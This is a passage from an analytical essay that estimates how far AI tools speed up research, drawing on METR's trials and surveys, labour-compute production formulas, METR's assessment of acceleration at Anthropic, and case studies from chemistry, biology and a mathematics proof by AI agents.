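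METR's early-2025 trial is a reason for caution about self-reports. It randomly assigned open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The trial had only 16 developers, but METR knows of no other study that compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

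METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It asked about speed and value separately because AI can lead people to do quick but unimportant work. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project hardly needs one. The median worker reported being 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

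| Measure | Group | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| AI tokens generated, June 2026 against November 2025 | Median OpenAI researcher | Over 50 |
| Code added per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Typical Anthropic engineer | 8 |
| Self-reported output with AI against without, March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | 4 |
| Self-reported speed with AI against without, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3 |
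| Self-reported value with AI against without, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 |

The rows cover different groups and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the multiples fall steadily as the measure gets closer to useful research, which is what you would expect if much of the extra activity had little value.

The survey answers may still be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown, although the trial involved different people using AI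 in a particular kind of work.

If people in 2026 overestimated their speed by the same factor of 1.5, the survey's estimate of 3 would become 2 and Anthropic's estimate of 4 would become 2.7. But there is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error. Kwa attributes part of the trial's error to inexperience with AI, which would hardly apply to Anthropic's staff.

Respondents can be asked what they would give up for AI, so that they don't have to imagine how long a task would have taken without it. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1.67. This is lower than most of the direct estimates, but the trade was hypothetical.

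METR's survey also asked people how they divide their working time between activities, which is close to the number Kwa had to guess. METR did not have the capacity to analyse those answers. The answers may not be very reliable, because the most common sign of bad data in the survey was an impossible division of time, such as activities that added up to 150 per cent or more.

### What has changed since the trial

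The 19 per cent slowdown is weak evidence about the tools researchers use now. The trial took place when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current, and that model could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks, according to Anthropic. Claude's share of the code Anthropic merged rose from low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Developers also have more practice now. METR's respondents averaged seven months of experience with coding agents.

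The gap between developers' beliefs and measured times may also have changed, but it has become harder to check. METR ran another trial in late 2025. Since then, Kwa says, developers' preference for working with AI has ruled out a randomised trial. Those who gain the most from AI are probably the least willing to work without it, so a trial of the remaining volunteers would tend to underestimate the effect. As the tools improve, tasks done without AI also take longer relative to those done with it, which makes each trial more expensive.

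For future surveys, METR recommends asking managers how much more value their staff produce, because managers may be less biased than the staff. It also suggests making the questions about giving up AI more realistic by taking access away from some respondents for a month after they name their price for losing it.

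## AI companies: researchers' work against computing power

Researcher uplift does not include experimental compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas by training and running models. Experimental compute is the world-bound part of AI research, much as growing cultures was for the enzyme designers. Forecasters rarely have records of how long AI projects spent waiting for chips, so they mostly use an output elasticity instead of a time share.

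### Greenblatt's rule

To get from uplift to progress, Kwa borrowed a rule from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Greenblatt explained it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on Redwood's blog:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the speed at which research improves AI software, and compute means experimental compute. All three quantities equal 1 at the start.

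The exponents add up to 1 because if everyone at the company worked X times faster and had X times the experimental compute, the whole research process should run X times faster. (This ignores that more chips running side by side are slightly less useful than faster chips.) The split between labour and compute is a guess. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Greenblatt intends the rule for changes of less than about 30-fold.

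"Labour" in the rule means serial labour acceleration, Greenblatt's name for researcher uplift. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Kwa's simplest model gave an uplift of 2.83 for Anthropic's researchers. With compute held fixed, that uplift multiplies progress by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling progress takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

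These figures cover only software. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers get faster. Overall progress therefore speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × software speed-up + ⅓

An uplift of 2.83 then makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. To double overall progress, software must improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 5.3. Kwa compares the lower figure, 3.5, with the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress in Anthropic's safety policy. But that threshold concerns overall capabilities, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

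The guessed exponent matters a great deal:

| Exponent on labour | Software progress with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double software progress | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Others have proposed different values for the uplift needed to double overall progress. As Greenblatt understands it, the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, requires an uplift of around 8. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4, so the required uplift would be about 40. Greenblatt's formula gives 40 only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, which is lower than any value Greenblatt considers plausible. Greenblatt also doubted that the observed uplift was 4, and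 put it at about 1.55.

Progress can be fast even if the exponent on labour is low, because compute is growing too. Kwa points out that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies the research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. But some of that growth only keeps progress at its old pace, because new ideas get harder to find.

### What 55 per cent means in three formulas

Greenblatt's 0.55 is an output elasticity, not a share of time. It gives the same results as a thought-bound share of 55 per cent in Amdahl's formula only for small changes.

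A third formula lets the user choose how well thought can make up for missing compute:

progress = [α × labour^ρ + (1 − α) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is labour's share and ρ is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution σ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into Greenblatt's rule. With ρ = −1 and compute held at 1, it becomes 1/(1 − α + α/labour), which is Amdahl's formula. (That corresponds to σ = 0.5. In Kwa's calculation about code, Amdahl's formula applied at σ = 0, because researchers could move the hours they saved to other work. They can't turn saved hours into chips.)

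Whenever ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, labour^ρ shrinks to zero and leaves

(1 − α)^(1/ρ)

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from Forethought, considers the case where α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. In that case, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could improve AI software at most 32 times as fast as today, since 0.5^(−5) is 32. If α is 0.55 instead, the limit rises to 54 times.

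| Speed of labour | Amdahl's formula, 55% | Limited substitution, 55%, ρ = −0.2 | Greenblatt's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| 2.83 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.22 | 14 | 45 |
| No limit | 2.22 | 54 | No ceiling |

At an uplift of 2.83, the last two columns differ by less than 3 per cent, and no measurement of AI progress is nearly that precise. Data from today's companies might rule out Amdahl's formula but would hardly distinguish the other two. A forecast for researchers who think a thousand times faster depends on which formula is right.

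### Estimating substitution from data

Most estimates of ρ come from the wider economy, where the inputs are workers and equipment. According to the Forethought essay, they range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of 6.

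There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, while a forecast for AI has to cover changes of a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of adding workers to a factory, not of making them faster or cleverer. An AI company can also test an idea on a smaller model or stop a failing experiment early, options with no real equivalent in a factory. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments.

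The essay concludes that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly on the grounds that a ceiling below 10 seems implausible given everything researchers could do with abundant thought. The claim about the ceiling may be right, but it is a judgement about the answer, so it isn't independent evidence for ρ.

A commenter on the essay raised the more basic problem that the ceiling depends on where the calculation starts. Suppose an AI company had today's chips but only one researcher, who thought ten times slower than normal. With a ρ of −0.4, a calculation starting from that company would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed it up only a few times, yet today's companies are already far faster than it would be. The formula gives a sensible ceiling only if labour and compute are in balance at the start. That would be a strange coincidence now, because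 compute has been growing much faster than labour.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate substitution from AI companies' own choices. For *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* (2025), they gathered figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company always picks the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, then

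ln(compute / labour) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other will buy much more compute. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not put a ceiling on research progress.

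Their other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. It divides a company's compute by the size of a frontier training run and adjusts the price to match. This gave a σ of −0.10. Since the true value can't be negative, the estimate is in effect zero, meaning that extra thought could not make up for missing experiments at all.

The same history can support both answers. In a hypothetical example, compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's compute use per researcher and the size of frontier training runs both grow 100-fold.

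| What counts as the input | Amount per researcher | Price relative to wages | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 times as much | One tenth | 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | Unchanged | 10 times as high | 0 |

The company appears to respond strongly to the falling price in the first row but not at all to the rising price in the second.

Which row to use depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. The Forethought essay offers some evidence that they can. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments had been the limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the AI researchers Forethought interviewed in 2024 said some techniques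 work only at large scale. The true value for AI research as a whole probably lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

The basic estimate may also be too high because the method treats every change in the mix of inputs as a response to prices. Companies learned during those years that bigger models work better, so they would probably have bought more compute per researcher even if the price of compute had stayed the same.

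### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

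The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
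| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

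Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data from public models alone could also fit a single jump in spring 2026 followed by growth at the old rate. But Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, and METR considered whether this was because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

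METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

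Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Those bottleneck details would have been some of the best evidence on how far compute limits AI research. METR says it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

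The assessment doesn't give an uplift, but others have inferred one. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, starts from a doubling of overall progress. Since some progress comes from larger training runs, software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up, so the uplift needed to maintain the new pace keeps growing, and Cotra guesses that it is now about 10.

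In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Cotra thinks this is surprisingly close to 10. The match is weak support because staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR's earlier trial found that developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

### Tadepalli's reply

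Growth in experimental compute could explain part of what METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, because they have more ideas ready to test and each extra chip is worth more.

Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI multiplies labour by K and the price of compute stays the same, the company should also multiply its experimental compute by K. Progress then rises by

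K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

and 55 per cent of the effect, measured in logarithms, comes from AI's help to researchers. Applying this split to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, 36 per cent to extra experimental compute and 20 per cent to other factors.

This makes a large difference to the implied uplift. Suppose that 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI and the compute it made worth buying. Together they would have raised the pace of overall progress to 1.72 times the old rate, which by Greenblatt's figures means software improving 2.1 times as fast. With no extra compute, that takes an uplift of 3.8. If compute grew in step with labour, an uplift of 2.1 is enough. (Both figures leave out Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find.)

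The most doubtful assumption is the constant price. To get more experimental compute, Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training runs and paying customers, and each further chip probably costs more than the last. If the extra cost rises with the amount of compute, the best response to a higher uplift is a smaller purchase:

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip when compute doubles | Growth in compute when uplift is 2 | AI's part of the joint effect | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
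|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2-fold | 1.3 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.2 times | 81% | 64% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli concedes the assumption of a constant cost is probably wrong. He thinks the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to deserve 80 per cent of the credit. That is a steep rise, but even a 1.5-fold rise puts AI's share above half.

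The exponents are another weak point, because Greenblatt guessed them. With a constant price, an exponent of 0.3 on labour would reduce AI's share to 24 per cent, and 0.7 would raise it to 56 per cent. Tadepalli answers that AI companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. This is reasonable, but it assumes that companies have already found the right balance in a market that changes every few months.

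Anthropic may also have been slow to adjust. Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve 80 per cent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and doubts that a leading AI company would neglect such an important decision for so long.

The argument would be much stronger with data on experimental compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But this total includes training and serving customers, and experimental compute would explain some of the acceleration only if it had grown faster than it did before October 2025. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute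 between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Anthropic has since proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute. A record of experimental compute going back to 2024 would do much to settle the dispute.

Both percentages could be right, because they measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the faster researchers, and AI was responsible for the full 80 per cent. Tadepalli's figure is closer to what faster researchers would have achieved with the compute they already had. A thought-bound share is meant to measure this second effect, the result of speeding up thinking while everything else stays the same.

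### Getting more from each experiment

All of these calculations treat labour and compute as separate inputs, but good judgement can reduce the compute a project needs. The Forethought essay cites a survey in which Lifland and Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster AI progress would go if everyone doing research at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was 6 times.

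Under Greenblatt's rule, with compute held fixed, researchers would have to work 26 times as fast to improve software 6 times as fast. If the guess is right and refers to software, a company full of its best researchers would get about as much from the same chips as one whose median researchers worked 26 times as fast. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence. Some of the gain would also presumably come from quicker work rather than better choices of experiment.

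In principle, thought could even replace the chips. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an unlimited number of AI researchers simulating experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be hopeless in practice, but it means that no limit set by compute is absolute.

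## Why the estimates differ so much

Forecasters give researchers' work an exponent of about 0.55 at AI companies, while observers in 1957 saw industrial chemists thinking alone 6 per cent of the time. The first figure is a guess about how output responds to labour and the second is a count of what people were doing, so the gap between them says little about chemistry or AI. The main figures from the seven cases are:

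| Field | Method | Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemists | Observers at random moments | Labour-time share | 6–56%, depending on what counts as thinking |
| Engineering design | Alarms at random moments | Labour-time share | 38% alone, 63% including work with others |
| Engineering design | Tracking work packages | Touch time as a share of a job's duration | 38% |
| Car brakes | Design structure matrix | Total work, including rework | 2.7 times the first pass |
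| Drug and enzyme design | Durations of laboratory steps | Elapsed-time share of one round | 7–28%, with thinking times assumed |
| Drug and enzyme design | Counting rounds | Serial depth | 3–11 rounds |
| Medical scientists | Labelling job tasks | Share of tasks | 20–79% |
| Bench scientists | Survey during the 2020 closures | Research time lost to closed laboratories | 22–33% |
| AI researchers | Asking people for a reasonable value | Share of time spent coding before AI | About 50% |
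| AI researchers | Interviews about a real project | Implied share of project time | 34–94% |
| AI companies | Judgement | Output elasticity of labour | 0.55, with 0.3 and 0.7 also plausible |

Nobody in any of these cases measured a critical-path share, which is what you would most want for predicting a finishing date.

Much of the spread comes from choices about how to count. Each row below describes a single piece of work, and the share limited by thinking changes only because of the counting choice.

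| Choice | Example | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as thinking | Industrial chemists | 6% | 56% |
| Critical path or working hours | Invented three-round project | 16% | 71% |
| Following the job or the engineer | Invented three-person office | 25% | 100% |
| How easily code replaces other work | AI researchers' coding share after AI, starting from 50% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Faster thinking or perfect foresight | Invented eleven-round enzyme project | 8% | 91% |

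### Talk, and other thinking that speeds up unevenly

Communication accounts for 44 of the 50 percentage points between the lowest and highest estimates for chemists. Halbert and Ackoff found that chemists spent 44 per cent of the day communicating, or 51 per cent of their productive time, which excludes personal time and the miscellaneous category. In *Longitudinal Study of Australian Engineering*, young engineers estimated that they spent about 60 per cent of their time interacting with other people. Whether conversation counts as thought-bound therefore determines about half of the estimate for both groups.

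Estimates depend on how activities are categorized, even when the work involves no conversation. In the study by Hales that Robinson reviews, design work took up 47 per cent of the designers' time under one list of activities and 22 per cent of the same designers' time under another.

Using a single share also assumes that AI speeds up all thinking equally, which it has not done so far. The researchers in Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution, not research judgement. If a job were entirely thinking, half of it coding, and AI made only the coding eight times faster, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1.78. Putting the whole job's thinking share of 100 per cent into the formula would give 8.

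### Speeding up people, projects and companies

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt separates four of them:

| Meaning | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | Having AI, or having everyone work X times faster without it |
| Parallel labour acceleration | Having AI, or having X times as many similar staff without it |
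| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | For example, the share of code that AI wrote |

A fourfold serial speedup helps much more than four times the staff, because extra people can't shorten a series of steps that must be done in order. Greenblatt estimates that this speedup would make AI research about 2.15 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would be only 1.75 times as fast, because part of it comes from larger training runs.

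Current work acceleration can be large even when AI has barely helped. Suppose a researcher worked 40 hours last week and spent one of them using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 79 hours without AI, an acceleration of almost 2. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent the extra hour on the other work, which would have gone slightly better.

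### A share measured today describes today

Estimates of the share of time spent thinking also depend on when they are made, because the share changes with how fast researchers think. For example, a hypothetical AI company might spend 55 per cent of its time on thinking and the rest on experiments, with no way to substitute one for the other. Thinking would take up 92 per cent of the time if its researchers thought ten times more slowly, and 11 per cent if they thought ten times faster.

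Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use slower companies to argue about faster ones. If a laboratory with fewer researchers and less time, but the same total computing power, would make much less progress, then a laboratory with an army of automated researchers should make much more. How well this works depends on the formula, here with labour's share or exponent at 55 per cent:

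| Speed of thought | Pace by Amdahl's formula | Pace by Greenblatt's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times | 1.98 | 3.5 |

Under Greenblatt's rule, slowing down and speeding up have mirror-image effects, so the argument holds. Under Amdahl's formula, slowing everyone down cuts progress by a factor of 6, while speeding everyone up increases it by a factor of 2. Someone who believes computing power is a hard limit can therefore agree that the slow company would be hopeless and still expect little from the fast one. But they have to explain why the limit starts to matter at about the speed of today's researchers, which seems a bit convenient.

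However, Epoch AI argued in its 2025 essay on automation that software libraries and then AI tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically accelerating it. This is some evidence that the remaining tasks soon become the limit. But it predates the tools of 2026, so it can't show whether those have had a larger effect.

Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure the share of time its researchers now spend coding. A share close to the old one would point to an elasticity of substitution near 1, a much lower share to a lower elasticity, and a much higher share to a higher one. This would be easy to measure, but it assumes that researchers aren't coding more just because they enjoy it.

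### How much the fields really differ

Some of the apparent differences between fields come from what the studies chose to count. Chemists were visibly thinking alone for 6 per cent of their time, while design engineers did technical work alone for 38 per cent. The engineers' category partly covers data treatment and written communication, so a fairer comparison would add those to the chemists' figure.

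| What counts | Chemists | Chemists, leaving out equipment time | Design engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done mostly alone | 27% | 38% | 38% |
| The same, plus work with others | 46% | 65% | 63% |

The sixfold gap shrinks to a factor of 1.4, and equipment seems to account for the rest. The data don't justify a match as close as the one in the last two columns, because the categories don't correspond exactly and the two studies are about fifty years apart. Still, a chemist away from the bench seems to divide the day much as an engineer does.

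Fields differ in how much they rely on equipment, as was evident again in 2020, when bench scientists lost far more research time than mathematicians did. They also differ in the number and length of their experimental rounds, but working hours don't show this because a scientist can do something else while the cells grow.

### Biology at 5 per cent and at 90

Two estimates for biology are very far apart. In Blekhman's illustration, literature review and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project's timeline, so speeding them up could make the project at most 1.05 times as fast. Amodei expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly ten times the usual pace. For faster thinking alone to produce a tenfold speed-up, thinking would have to take up at least 90 per cent of the timeline if AI made it instantaneous, or 91 per cent if AI thought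 100 times faster than people.

Blekhman gives 5 per cent as a hypothetical, and Amodei describes the contents of his essay as guesses, at best educated ones, so neither figure is a measurement.

They also count different things. Blekhman estimates how long one project takes, while Amodei estimates how much a whole field progresses. This matters, for example, when Amodei explains why he doesn't predict more. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, so a single share in Amdahl's formula can't explain why one is more believable than the other. Serial depth can explain it, because some experiments have to wait for others, which rules out finishing everything within a year. But many discoveries don't depend on each other, so many projects could run side by side over the longer period.

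Amodei includes better experiments and new tools as well. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. His main example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If that is right, gene editing spent decades waiting for an idea, even though biologists in every laboratory were waiting for cultures to grow. (Hindsight probably flatters this argument. Some of the work done in those 25 years may have been needed before anyone could have had the idea.)

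It doesn't take extreme assumptions to get from one figure to the other. Start with Blekhman's project, 5 per cent thinking and 95 per cent everything else:

| Change | Speed of one project | Output of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking takes no time | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| … and better choices halve the number of rounds | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| … and new methods halve the length of each round | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| … and 2.4 times as many projects run at once | 4.2 | 10 |

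These factors are invented, and the last one requires more laboratories, staff and money. But they show that someone could accept both Blekhman's 5 per cent and Amodei's tenfold. Any disagreement would then have to be about the other three rows, which nobody has measured for biology as a whole.

Blekhman's best evidence is how long researchers have to wait. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and approvals for work on people or animals add more. Blekhman also describes Capable, a start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours, and concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. The company built its own animal facility, got protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. AI drug design is only one of its platform's six modules.

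That seems right, but it also means the waiting time can change. In ordinary medicinal chemistry, design and analysis take two days of a 15-day round, or 13 per cent. If making and testing took one day instead of 13, the same two days would be 67 per cent of the round, and the most that faster thinking could speed it up would rise from a factor of 1.15 to a factor of 3. Blekhman's proposal to speed up grants, approvals and reviews would make AI more useful for the same reason.

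The two essays also consider different AI systems. Blekhman writes about the tools scientists had in 2026 and expects them to transform science eventually, much as computers raised productivity only after firms had reorganised around them. Amodei's 5 to 10 years start once an AI system can do nearly everything a biologist does, including directing experiments and inventing methods. Amodei expects such a system to find ways round many of the delays Blekhman lists, given time. Their main disagreement is probably over whether that would take years or decades.

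A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay proposed an experiment that would help. Whenever an AI system ranks drug candidates, the laboratory would test two or three low-ranked ones alongside the top set. Over many screens, the difference in hit rates would show how much the system's judgement improved the selection. If the top candidates succeeded no more often than the low-ranked ones, better thinking would not be saving any rounds of testing.

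### Mathematics as the limiting case

Proofs don't require lab experiments, so there should be almost no limit to how much faster thinking can speed up mathematics. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down: a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. It took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it.

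Nobody had worked on the problem continuously since 1934, and the agents could read what mathematicians had written about it in the meantime. Dividing the roughly 90 years it had been open by the agents' 88 hours therefore would not give a meaningful speed-up.

A more careful calculation starts from the fact that any waiting the agents did must have fitted into the 105 hours. Suppose a team of people following the same route would have needed a year, or 8,766 hours. At most 1.2 per cent of that year could have been world-bound, so the thought-bound share would be at least 98.8 per cent and the ceiling at least 83. If the team would have needed longer, the minimum share would be higher. The calculation leaves out peer review, which for a paper of this importance could easily take longer than the proof did.

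The 88 hours depended on the number of agents as well as their speed. The successful group involved about 10,000 agents at once, which would amount to about 100 years of a single agent's time if all of them had run from start to finish. Much of that work was presumably redundant, but one agent alone would surely have taken far longer than 88 hours.

Thinking also involves steps that have to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on the main problem, and later collected the most useful ideas from each group and shared them with the others. More agents might not have shortened those steps much, although faster ones would have.

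Communication and computing power also bear on how to count. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, or about eight a second over the 88 hours. Conversation among chemists can speed up only so far, but among AI agents it's as limited by thinking as anything else they do. OpenAI also moved agents from other famous problems to this one when it began to look promising, so even in mathematics the computing power to do the thinking was scarce.

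The difference between fields is real at the extremes, because bacteria take a night to grow however we define thinking. Thinking makes up about 8 per cent of a round of enzyme experiments that includes one day of it, and it made up nearly 100 per cent of the work on this proof.

### Converting one figure into another

Most conversions need a second number, which often comes from a different kind of study.

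| From | To | Also needed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought-bound share p | Speed-up | Speed of thought s | 1 / (1 − p + p/s) |
| Speed-up S | Thought-bound share | Speed of thought s | (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s) |
| Labour-time share h | Elapsed-time share | Touch time a, as a fraction of calendar time | h × a |
| Elapsed-time share e | Critical-path share | Thinking o that people could do while waiting, as a fraction of calendar time | (e − o) / (1 − o) |
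| Thinking t and waiting w per round | Elapsed-time share | Nothing, if all rounds are alike | t / (t + w) |
| Critical-path share | Elasticity of project speed | Nothing, for small changes | The two are equal |

The first two rules assume that people carry out the same steps and that no steps overlap. If other paths in the project have slack, the speed-up also stops once one of them becomes critical.

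In the invented three-round project, the scientist thinks for 71 per cent of working hours and works on 7 days out of 21. Multiplying 71 per cent by 7/21 gives an elapsed-time share of 24 per cent. Two of the 21 days are design work that could happen during an incubation, so o is 2/21 and the critical-path share is 16 per cent.

The same rule is rougher with real data. Engineers did technical work for 63 per cent of their time, and someone was working on the typical aerospace package for 38 per cent of its time. The product is 24 per cent, which would cap the speed-up of a job at 1.3 times. The 24 per cent is probably a little low, because the 63 per cent is an average over the engineers' whole day, including breaks and administration, which aren't part of the time spent working on the package. The true figure for those offices is more likely between 24 and 38 per cent, if the waiting stays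 fixed. The calculation also combines data from a British engine maker and American aerospace firms, so it's only a rough guide to either.

The multiplication also fails if several people work on a job at once, because their hours overlap. An analyst would then need to know when the job could not proceed until someone finished thinking.

Converting a share from before a speed-up into one from after it requires the elasticity of substitution σ. If people always divide their time in the most productive way, Kwa's formulas imply that

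new odds = old odds × s^(σ − 1)

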